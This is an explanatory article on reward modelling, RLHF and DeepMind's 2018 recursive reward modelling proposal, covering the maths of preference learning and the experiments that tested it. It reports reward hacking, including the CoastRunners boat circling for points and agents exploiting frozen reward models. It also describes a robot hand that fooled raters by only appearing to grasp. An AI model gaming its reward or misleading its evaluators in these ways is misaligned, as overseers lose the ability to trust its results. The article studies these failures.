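# Recursive reward modelling: teaching an AI system its goal through human feedback

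## Why a designer teaches a reward instead of writing one

Recursive reward modelling is a proposed way of training AI systems on tasks whose results people find hard to judge. It builds on a simpler method called reward modelling. People judge samples of a system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the designer trains the system to score well by that second model. In the recursive version, systems trained in earlier rounds help people judge behaviour in later rounds. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out the idea at the AI laboratory DeepMind in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The simpler method is much more widely used. It is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

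### Rewards, written and gamed

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn a high score, called the reward. The agent observes its situation and acts, and a rule scores the result. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Training adjusts the policy so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a thermostat as a minimal example. The thermostat gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. After many attempts it settles on a policy like "on below 70, off above".

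To write a reward, the designer, meaning the person or organisation whose intentions the system should follow, has to define exactly what counts as success. For a thermostat this takes one line, and games already come with a score. Most work that people want done is harder to define. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it isn't clear what function of camera images and joint angles would be high for a well-scrambled egg and low for everything else. The designer may recognise a good result at once and still have no formula for it.

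When designers write a reward, they choose something measurable that usually goes along with what they want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes how this can go wrong. OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. OpenAI assumed that the score would still reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent steered into an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

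Training had taught the agent to score highly, but in a way the designer did not intend. This is called reward hacking. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention another agent, which quit a game early to avoid losing points. They explain that careful designers keep running into this problem because a reward for final success alone is often too rare for an agent to learn from. The designer therefore adds smaller rewards for steps along the way, and each one gives the agent another way to collect points without doing the job.

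### What a person can tell the system

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. But people can give feedback in several forms, which have quite different requirements.

A demonstration demands the most from the person, who has to do the task well. That rules out tasks beyond the person's skill and bodies that people can't easily steer, such as a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape. Kaufmann and colleagues add that agents trained this way struggle to outperform whoever gave the demonstration, and that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Even a good demonstration leaves the goal uncertain, because many different rewards could explain the same behaviour.

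Corrections take less work, since the person only changes a few steps of something the system did. But the person still has to imagine a better course of action. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a household robot that drips on the carpet while carrying a mop. To correct it, the owner must work out that it should have walked around the carpet.

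Giving a score doesn't require that kind of invention. The person watches and gives a number, say from 1 to 10. But the scale has to stay consistent, so that a 7 means the same on Monday morning as on Friday afternoon, and the same from one person as from another.

Written feedback carries far more detail than a number. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, cites a finding that it takes people about three times as long as choosing between outputs, which seems a reasonable amount of time for the detail it provides. But turning free text into a training signal is not straightforward. People also avoid some kinds of instruction when left to themselves. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played ten games each, with one person teaching the other through messages. Teachers judged the learner's play in 63% of games, described what was desirable in 34%, and told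 the learner what to do in only 6%. In that game, spelling out the best route was harder than naming the features of a good one.

A comparison is the least demanding kind of feedback. The rater, a person who judges on the designer's behalf, only has to say which of two outputs is better, and needs neither a scale nor the ability to do the task. Someone who can't write a decent poem can often still pick the better of two. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what they preferred.

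The drawback is that each judgment provides very little information, at most one bit if the rater has to choose a side. The judgment is also purely relative. As Lambert notes, the preferred answer need not be correct, and both answers may be wrong. Some interfaces let raters say how strongly they prefer one side. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, but training used only which side the rater preferred.

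Comparisons became the standard form of feedback, probably more because people find them convenient than because they make the best training data. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six kinds of feedback across ten simulated environments. For scores, they penalised the squared gap between predicted and given values. They turned corrections and demonstrations into comparisons, ranking the corrected version above the original and the expert's behaviour above random behaviour. Judgements about general features of behaviour usually worked best, with exceptions such as a swimming task, where demonstrations did. However, software simulated all of this feedback, so the experiment measures how useful each form is to the learner but not how much effort it takes a person to produce.

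### The training loop

With comparisons as the feedback, the method runs as follows.

1. The current policy produces outputs, for instance two answers to the same question or two short clips of a simulated robot.
2. Raters look at the pairs and record which output they prefer in each.
3. The designer fits a reward model to the comparisons collected so far. For text, this is usually a language model with a small extra layer that produces one number per answer.
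4. The policy trains by reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the reward.
5. The improved policy produces new outputs, and the process returns to the first step.

Training a reward model saves human time. Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for raters to watch, but a trained reward model can score any number of attempts. Leike and colleagues also see a benefit in separating *what* the system should achieve from *how* it achieves it, because a designer can then examine the learned reward apart from the policy, or attach a more capable agent to the same reward model.

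Repeating the sampling, judging and fitting matters because the policy writes different things as it changes, and old comparisons may have little bearing on them. Christiano and colleagues ran the three steps at the same time, each feeding the next. Language-model developers have more often worked in stages. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, Lambert reports about 10,000 examples to teach the question-and-answer format, then 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

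### From choices to numbers

Raters supply choices, while the policy needs numbers to train on. The usual bridge between them is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every item a positive strength, and let the chance that a judge picks A over B equal A's share of their combined strength. An item of strength 3 then beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Reward models work with the logarithm of strength, which can be negative as well as positive. Writing r(A) for the reward of output A, the Bradley–Terry model becomes:

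P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. It equals one half when the two rewards are equal and approaches 1 as A's reward increases relative to the other. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of one beating the other. A reward difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

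The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward leaves every prediction the same. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to another reward.

To fit the model, the designer needs a measure of how badly it predicts. The standard loss for one comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

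loss = −ln P(the choice the rater made)

If the reward model gives A a reward 1 higher than B's, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will choose A. If the rater does choose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. Each choice of A widens the gap between the two rewards slightly, in proportion to 0.27, and each choice of B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, these changes cancel and the gap stays at 1, so the size of the gap comes to reflect how often raters choose A.

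Raters also make mistakes. The plain formula gives a mistake on an obvious pair almost no probability, so when the rewards differ by 10, a single wrong click adds 10 to the loss and pulls the whole fit towards that answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random one time in ten. This caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95% and the loss from any single comparison at about 3.

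### Keeping the policy near its starting point

A reward model's scores are trustworthy only for outputs somewhat like the ones raters have compared. For other outputs the scores are guesses, some of which will be far too high, and reinforcement learning is good at finding the outputs that get them. Lambert describes runs that ended in repeated text, sudden switches of language or strings of special characters. These are all cases of overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising after quality has begun to fall.

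The common remedy, still part of most RLHF in 2026, is to charge the policy for moving away from the model it started as. The policy then trains to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. To estimate it, the designer samples outputs from the new policy, divides each output's new probability by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. An output that has become ten times more likely has a log ratio of ln 10, about 2.3. The designer also chooses β, the penalty per unit of divergence.

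The best possible policy under this objective gives each output its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model would write two answers equally often, and one has a reward 1 higher than the other. With β at 1, the trained policy writes the better-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other. With β at 0.1, it does so about 22,000 times as often. An answer that the starting model would never write stays at zero probability in either case, so the penalty limits what training can discover as well as the damage it can do. The penalty also makes sense only if the starting model is worth staying close to, which is true of a pretrained language model but not of a thermostat that flips its switch at random.

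### Mispredicted judgements and mistaken judgements

Suppose OpenAI had hired raters to compare clips of CoastRunners, and the trained boat had still ended up in the lagoon. That could have happened for two quite different reasons.

Perhaps the raters preferred boats that were heading for the finish, which were usually moving fast. A reward model could fit those comparisons by rewarding speed, and would then highly reward a boat racing round in circles. The raters would have objected to that boat if they had seen it, so the reward model has mispredicted their judgements.

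Or perhaps the clips were too short for the raters to tell that the boat was circling, so they preferred whichever clip showed more targets being knocked down. A reward model could predict their judgements perfectly and still lead the boat into the lagoon, because those judgements did not reflect what the designer wanted.

The survey *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) similarly separates the limitations of reward modelling from those of human feedback. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. A designer can look for misprediction by checking the reward model against comparisons held out of its training, and can reduce it by collecting more comparisons, particularly of the policy's latest outputs. The drift penalty also helps by keeping the policy near outputs that the reward model has some basis for scoring.

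None of this does much to correct mistaken judgements. Comparisons held back for testing contain the same mistakes as those used for training, so the reward model passes the test despite having learned them. More comparisons from the same raters, under the same conditions, only teach it to reproduce the mistakes more faithfully. The boat-race raters needed longer clips, but when people can't judge a task well however long they look, they need another kind of help. Leike and colleagues proposed making reward modelling recursive for such tasks.

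## Simulated robots and Atari players taught by comparing short clips

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, tested reward modelling on simulated robots and Atari video games. People can judge performance on these tasks without help, and each task has a score. The team hid the score from the agent and used it only to measure its progress. This let them compare an agent taught by people with one trained on the true score.

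The team blacked out the on-screen score, since a reward model could otherwise have learned to read it. They also hid from the agent when a game or robot trial had ended. A simulation that stops whenever the robot falls reveals that falling is bad, and the team wanted that information to come from the raters.

### What the raters did

Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the method. For each comparison they watched two clips, 1.5 seconds long for the robots and 1.7 seconds for the games. They chose the left clip, the right clip, a tie or "can't tell", and the team discarded pairs marked "can't tell". The instructions told raters to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Before judging an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. They typically took three to five seconds to answer.

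The team chose the shortest clips for which judging time began to grow in step with clip length, because with very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was going on. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per second of footage. With single frames, the team would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results.

A rater chooses between two clips without indicating which moments were good. The reward model therefore gives a reward to every time step, adds these up over each clip, and puts the two totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. Over many comparisons, the model learns to give higher rewards to the kinds of moment that keep appearing in preferred clips.

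Christiano and colleagues tried to ask raters about the most informative pairs, to make good use of their time. This approach is known as active learning. They trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons so far. They then drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions varied most.

Suppose the three models predict a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that a rater prefers the left clip. They can't all be right, and the rater's answer will help show which is closest. If all three predict 50%, the average is the same, but they all rate the clips as about equally good, and the rater's answer will improve them very little.

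Choosing pairs of clips by estimated uncertainty helped less than one might expect, and some tasks went better when the team picked pairs at random. The team called its measure of uncertainty a crude approximation.

### Results against the true score

Raters made 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop to the right. Agents trained on these comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true score, although their training was less stable. The team also ran the experiments with a simulated rater, a program that always preferred the higher-scoring clip. Human answers were between 50% and 100% as useful as the program's, depending on the task.

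In one task with a four-legged robot, feedback from people worked better than feedback from the program. The team had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which turned out to be a helpful intermediate goal.

The seven Atari games were harder, and raters made 5,500 comparisons for each. On most games, training on their answers worked about as well as training on the program's, or slightly worse. In Beam Rider and Pong, 3,300 simulated answers were enough to match or come close to training on the true score. Agents improved substantially at Space Invaders and Breakout but never matched agents trained on the true score. In Q\*bert, the agent taught by people failed to finish the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent taught by people did better than the one trained on the true score. An agent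 exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores, but raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

The method was meant, though, to teach behaviour for which no score exists. Using their own comparisons, the researchers taught the one-legged robot to do backflips, land upright and repeat. This required 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated practice. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand, which produced a much less elegant flip. With another 1,300 comparisons, they taught an Enduro agent to drive level with other cars instead of passing them.

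People had to see only a small share of what the agents did, though the published figures differ. Christiano and colleagues put it at about 0.1% in the conference abstract and at less than 1% in another version of the paper. Their reported settings fit the higher figure better. In Atari, 5,500 pairs of clips amount to about five hours of footage out of more than 900 hours of play, or roughly 0.5%. For the backflip, the clips add up to 45 minutes out of 70 hours, or about 1%.

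At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, compared with $25 for the computing. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would gain little. But three of them, Leike, Martic and Legg, wrote in a DeepMind post, *Learning through human feedback* (2017), that the number, several hundred to several thousand per task, would have to fall before the method could be useful for real-world problems.

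### A hand that only appeared to grasp

In one experiment, the team wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Raters approved of these clips, so training reinforced the behaviour.

Here the raters were wrong because a flat image didn't show them how far the hand was from the object. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The case became a standard example for later theory about raters who see only part of what happened.

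### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons can only teach an agent about things it does. An agent that explores at random may never do anything worth preferring, particularly in a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore started their agents off with recordings of an expert game tester. The agents first learned to imitate the expert, then improved through comparisons.

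The researchers tested this on nine Atari games, with up to 6,800 comparisons per game. A program with access to the game score made most of the comparisons, which let the researchers run many more experiments, but they repeated the main ones with human contractors. Agents trained on both comparisons and demonstrations beat pure imitation in most of the games, and played better than people at Pong and Enduro.

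Demonstrations helped most where exploration was hard. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations did better after about 1,100 comparisons than one without them did after 6,800. A single recorded game was often enough. Across the experiments, demonstrations roughly halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

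Demonstrations could also hold the agent back, as in Enduro, where the expert was not very good and the agent imitated poor driving. The researchers also generated extra comparisons automatically by assuming that any clip of the expert was better than any early clip of the agent. This helped in the games that were hard to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the expert had never used the best strategy of sending the ball through a gap to bounce behind the wall.

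### How well the learned reward matched the score

Because Atari games have true scores, Ibarz and colleagues could check the reward model against them. For each stretch of play lasting about a minute, they plotted the total learned reward against the points scored. With a perfect reward model, all the dots would have fallen on a straight line.

In their 2018 proposal, Leike and colleagues judged from these plots that the match was good in Beam Rider, Hero and Q\*bert, and poor in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. One reason for the poor matches is that points are so rare in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge that most pairs of clips contain none, so comparing them provides little information. Another is that comparisons don't show how much better one clip is than the other. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100, so the reward model can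 learn how far apart the scores are only from other pairs that happen to fall in between.

Other mismatches came from the raters. Ibarz and colleagues found that when people compared the clips, the learned reward failed to match the game's score in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Breakout and Pong, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, which sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball and get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater penalised dying, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. Raters also gave the wrong answer in 5 to 10% of comparisons, which did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

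Raters were probably trying to help, like those who rewarded progress towards overtaking in Enduro. In these games, however, their hints often trapped the agent in repeating the same behaviour without making further progress. A rater who rewards a promising step is guessing how to do the task, and so loses part of the advantage of judging only results.

### Training against a frozen reward model

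A designer should be able to reuse a reward model that has learned the goal. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing the reward model from the most successful run of each game, so that it stopped learning, and training a new agent on it from scratch. One might have expected the new agent to learn faster, because its reward model was fully trained from the start.

The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these games it found behaviour that the reward model scored far too highly, which is severe overoptimisation. Researchers later measured overoptimisation in language models too.

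Hero is the most instructive case because its learned reward had matched the score well. But the researchers had measured that match using an agent trained alongside the reward model. A new agent starting from scratch could reach situations the old one had never encountered, where the reward model's predictions were unreliable. The match was also weaker over short periods than over long ones. Ibarz and colleagues noted that an agent can exploit a reward that comes slightly too early or too late, even if the total over a minute is about right.

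Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar failure in 2017, when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

Feedback during training corrects this kind of failure fairly directly. Once an agent relies on a loophole, the loophole appears in many of the clips that raters see. They mark those clips as bad, the reward model lowers its estimate of the reward for that behaviour, and the policy changes. Ibarz and colleagues saw scores dip temporarily during this process, but they found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models. The correction depends on raters recognising the loophole, so it would not have helped with the robot hand.

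Collecting comparisons throughout training also has drawbacks. At the 750 comparisons an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed, 6,800 comparisons take only about nine hours, but their contractors had to provide them in batches, about every six hours, as the agent improved. At that rate a full run lasts more than ten days, and someone has to be available throughout. Training a second agent requires fresh comparisons too, so a separate reward model is less reusable than it first appears. Raters can also correct a mistake only after the agent has made it, which is harmless in a video game but not with a physical robot near people.

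### Asking about behaviour before it happens

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) trained a reward model on human feedback before letting an agent act in the real environment. Their method trains a second model to predict how the environment responds to actions, and uses it to generate short hypothetical episodes. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward model learns from these labels.

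The method searches for four kinds of episode:

- ones on which several reward models disagree, as in Christiano and colleagues' choice of clips
- ones with very high predicted reward, where reward hacking would show up
- ones with very low predicted reward, which supply examples of danger
- ones unlike anything labelled so far

Each search maximises one of these quantities plus a bonus for realism:

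usefulness of the episode + λ × log(probability of the episode)

The probability comes from the model of the environment. If λ is too low, the episodes may be impossible or make no sense to the person judging them. If it is too high, they contain nothing surprising.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map and avoid a trap. The initial examples showed good results up and to the right of the starting point, so the reward model at first predicted even higher rewards beyond the goal in that direction. The search for high predicted reward found those positions, and the simulated user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could exploit it. The final reward model identified every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents trained with feedback on real behaviour failed 75% of the time.

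That comparison somewhat favours the method, because Reddy and colleagues designed the map so that an agent in training would hardly ever come near the trap, then moved the starting point for the test. When they tested in the same conditions as training, feedback on real behaviour worked as well or better. Hypothetical episodes are most useful when the agent will later face situations it rarely meets in training.

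All the users in these experiments were programs. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the approach with people, in a simulated 3D arena where an agent collected apples and could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that researchers could train a model of it. Contractors spent another ten hours judging invented episodes by drawing a curve with the mouse to show how the reward should rise and fall over each clip.

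Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and most of the remaining falls happened to the contractors while they were exploring. The agent ate two of the three apples on average. The contractors' curves rewarded being close to an apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to one and stand there. To fix this, Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written rule that gave a bonus when a nearby apple disappeared.

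Using invented episodes thus shifts human effort from correcting the agent to modelling its world. In this experiment, the modelling took sixteen times as long as the judging. Leike and colleagues had warned in 2018 that such models might leave out important details or produce videos that people couldn't understand.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

Early evidence that it helps to select which clips raters compare was weak. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble that Christiano and colleagues had used to select clips, because picking them at random worked just as well and was faster. Interest has revived with language models, where a rater may have to read two long answers instead of glancing at two clips. Experiments in 2026 have given mixed results.

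*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the most favourable result. The team attached 100 small networks to a reward model, and each network estimated the reward separately. A language model with nine billion parameters wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, and the algorithm picked the pair on which the 100 estimates disagreed most. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", and the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

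This system used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match one that had used 200,000 collected in advance. The choice of pairs accounts for only part of the gain. Updating the reward model and policy after every 64 comparisons was by itself a large improvement over collecting all the comparisons beforehand. Asghari and colleagues predict a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons by extrapolating a fitted curve. The rater was a simulation, a larger reward model trained on human judgements, and the same simulation decided which system's answers were better, so the experiment shows how quickly a policy can learn to satisfy that simulated rater.

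*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from actively choosing which pairs of answers to compare. The study trained models of up to seven billion parameters directly on comparisons of their latest answers, without a separate reward model. Active choice brought no consistent improvement over random pairs, and each round of choosing and updating took about twenty times as long. It did help one small model, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs.

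These results conflict less than they appear to. Oh and colleagues chose prompts on which the model's answers varied widely, then picked the pairs with the largest gap in estimated reward. A large gap means that the reward model already predicts with confidence which answer will be preferred, whereas Asghari and colleagues looked for pairs on which the reward estimates disagreed. Both experiments also drew fresh answers from the current policy, and Oh and colleagues suspect that these are informative enough that selecting among them helps little. The evidence for collecting comparisons throughout training is therefore much stronger than for any particular way of choosing them.

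Other recent work puts the choice on a firmer mathematical footing. A common rule is to ask the question with the highest mutual information, which measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward:

information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the reward were known

In the earlier example, the three models gave 90%, 50% and 10%. If each is equally likely to be right, the answer provides about a third of a bit of information about which one is. When all three give 50%, the answer provides no information. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses a different rule, with a guarantee on the number of comparisons that adapts to the difficulty of the problem. It reports consistent gains over earlier methods.

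Researchers have also begun to consider which questions people can answer well. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, allow for unreliable answers when two options are nearly identical or have almost nothing in common. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot chooses both the pair to show and the features the person should focus on.

Even a well-chosen question helps little if the rater can't answer it. Reddy and colleagues gave the examples of managing a public transport system and planning a long course of drug treatment, where a person may be unable to judge an agent's behaviour however it is presented. They suggested combining their method with recursive reward modelling. Asghari and colleagues propose something similar for language models, in which an AI system would explain why one answer is better and the rater would check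 the explanation.

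## The 2018 proposal to apply reward modelling recursively

In November 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed that when people cannot judge a result on their own, they should get help from agents that reward modelling has already trained on simpler tasks. A rater can pick the better of two clips of a hopping robot in a few seconds, but few people could do the same with two long pieces of machine code or two plans for releasing a new gene into an ecosystem. They write that people may be unable to judge a result because it is too technical or too large, because its effects take a long time to appear, or because it is unlike anything they know.

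"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" proposed recursive reward modelling as a direction for research and warned that the approach might not succeed. The paper considered only one agent serving one user, which set aside the question of whose preferences should count when people disagree.

### Two assumptions

The first assumption is that a system can learn its user's intentions accurately enough. Most people learn what others want, even though the concepts involved are vague. Machine learning models can also learn some vague concepts well, such as what makes a picture look like a cat and not a dog, if they have enough labelled examples. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that these models often fail on unfamiliar inputs, but did not think this ruled out the assumption.

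The second assumption is that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. "Easier" could mean taking less work or fewer insights. The backflip from 2017 is an example, since a person who can't do a backflip can still recognise one. If the assumption holds, people can train agents to do things that they can't do themselves. It also lets the recursion start, because an agent that only helps with judging should be easier to train than one that does the whole task.

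Leike and colleagues admit an exception to the assumption that checking a result is easier than producing it: tasks with very few possible answers, such as yes-or-no questions. If someone asks whether a chip design has any security flaws and the agent answers "no", checking the answer takes as much work as finding it. They argue that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce. This helps only if the user can tell a sound explanation from a merely convincing one, because otherwise training rewards explanations that convince the user, even if they are wrong.

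### Each agent helps people judge the next

The procedure is as follows.

1. People judge the work of agent 1 without help, and the designer trains it by ordinary reward modelling.
2. Agent 1 helps people judge the work of agent 2. A new reward model learns to predict these assisted judgements, and agent 2 trains on its scores.
3. Agent 2 helps people judge agent 3, and so on, with agent k − 1 always helping people to judge agent k.

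A helper providing this evaluation assistance might, for example, look up background information, summarise a large amount of data, solve a small problem that the person hands over, or interpret what is going on inside the new agent. The helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task of the agent being evaluated, or training the helper would be as hard as the original problem.

In the Future of Life Institute podcast *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike explained how he would plan this for an agent that designs computer chips. Even an expert could not understand the whole design, but would know what matters about a chip, such as its speed and how hot it gets. One helper could therefore produce a benchmark result and another a report on heat. If people can't judge the heat report either, they split that task up in the same way until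 they reach tasks they can judge directly.

Training then goes in the opposite order, starting with the simplest helpers and ending with the chip designer. A reward model learns to predict what all these people and helpers would conclude about the chip designer's work.

Leike and colleagues thought it might be better in practice to train all the agents together, so that each helper practises on the kind of work it will have to assess. The agents could be copies of a single model in different roles.

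### A fantasy novel judged at two levels

The main example in the 2018 proposal is an agent that writes fantasy novels. People would need help to train it because reading novels takes so long. At 250 words a minute, comparing two novels of 100,000 words each would take about 13 hours of reading. If training took 5,500 comparisons, as it did for an Atari game in 2017, the raters would have to read for 73,000 hours, or about 35 years of full-time work.

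At the first level, the designer trains an assistant to summarise plots, check spelling and grammar, describe how characters develop, and assess how well the prose flows. Raters judge its work on each task. For plot summaries, they might read a story and choose the more accurate of two summaries, which most educated people could do. A reward model learns from their choices.

At the second level, the main agent writes two novels. For each one, the assistant produces a summary, a list of errors and notes on the characters. A rater reads this material, perhaps with a few sample chapters, and decides which novel is better. A second reward model learns to predict these decisions, and the main agent trains on its scores.

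People therefore make the final judgement at both levels, but at the second level they depend heavily on the information the assistant supplies. Suppose a character dies in chapter 3 and reappears without explanation in chapter 20. If the summary leaves out the death, the rater won't notice the contradiction, and the main agent won't learn to avoid it.

The first level is also difficult when the text is long. A rater can check the summary of a short story by reading the story, but checking the summary of a novel means reading the whole novel, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save. One solution is to add a lower level, at which assistants summarise chapters. OpenAI later used a similar method to summarise whole books for raters who had not read them.

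With each new level, people do a smaller share of the evaluation. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which managers judge only the people who report to them, with help from other teams. They say such a company can solve problems that no single employee could solve or even judge, if every employee is very competent. Leike, Wu and Yeh, writing later for OpenAI, hoped that assistants would eventually do all the mental work of evaluation, so that people would only have to communicate their preferences.

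### A plan and its worst weakness

Leike and colleagues also give a more formal reason to think that helpers extend what people can judge. They borrow an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, from earlier work on AI debate.

In ordinary reward modelling, an agent proposes a plan x and a person accepts or rejects it. If φ(x) means "the person accepts plan x", the agent is looking for a way to make this statement true:

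∃x φ(x)

The symbol ∃ means "there exists", so the statement reads "there is a plan x that the person accepts". If the person can decide quickly, the search resembles a problem in the class NP, where a solution is quick to check but may take very long to find. For example, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take an enormous amount of time, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it.

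A helper makes harder problems accessible. Leike gave a simple case in the comments on *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), a post on the forum LessWrong that announced the proposal. One agent proposes a plan x, and another names its largest weakness y. The person decides whether y really is a weakness and how serious it is, then judges the plan in that light. If φ(x, y) means "plan x passes despite weakness y", the planning agent needs to make this statement true:

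∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

The symbol ∀ means "for all". The statement therefore reads "there is a plan x that passes whatever weakness y anyone raises".

Suppose the plan is to move a hospital into a new building over a weekend. It could go wrong in thousands of ways, too many for one person to think of. The second agent, a critic trained to point out flaws, reports that the new lifts are too narrow for the beds, which the person can check with a tape measure. If the plan's worst weakness turned out to be minor, the plan would survive the lesser ones too, so the person would need to judge only one weakness instead of thousands.

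The person's answers train both agents. The critic learns from whether its objection was good, and the planner learns from whether the plan passed. A third agent might reply to the objection, which adds another "there exists" to the statement. Each additional level lets the method handle a harder class of problem. Almost every formal statement that interests mathematicians needs only a finite number of these alternations, and Leike and colleagues took this as a sign that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks.

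None of this proves that the method works. In the formula, "for all y" covers every possible weakness, but a trained critic finds only those it has learned to find. If the critic misses the narrow lifts, the plan passes. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments, made a similar point in the same discussion, calling the analogy "loose" because the agents don't really find the best possible action at each step. The formula also treats φ as giving the right answer, but in practice φ is a person's opinion, which can be wrong.

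Leike and colleagues also cite, as support for their second assumption, the widespread belief that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly. However, that belief is about precisely defined problems whose answers a computer can check. It is weak evidence that a novel or a business strategy is easier to judge than to produce.

### Aspects that nobody checks

To use helpers, a person has to divide the evaluation into parts and then combine the results. In slides for a talk, *Scalable agent alignment* (2019), Leike showed how this might work for a research paper. Helpers report whether the paper is well written, whether it is novel, whether its experiments are correct, and whether its proofs are correct. In the example, three answers are "yes", one question doesn't apply, and the person approves the paper.

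Suppose the person had not thought to ask about novelty. An agent could then win approval by copying someone else's excellent published paper. Leike and colleagues therefore say that the breakdown has to be exhaustive, because the new agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. If a list covers nine aspects out of ten, the result can be much worse than 90% right, because training favours whatever scores well on those nine, and sacrificing the tenth may be the easiest way to score well on them.

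People may also not know what to ask. A commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a later LessWrong post, thought this was by far the most likely kind of failure, leaving aside cases where a system learns a different goal from the one it was trained on. The comment mentions a design for a fusion power generator. The people who want the generator may not understand their requirements in enough detail to ask the right questions about the design, let alone evaluate it.

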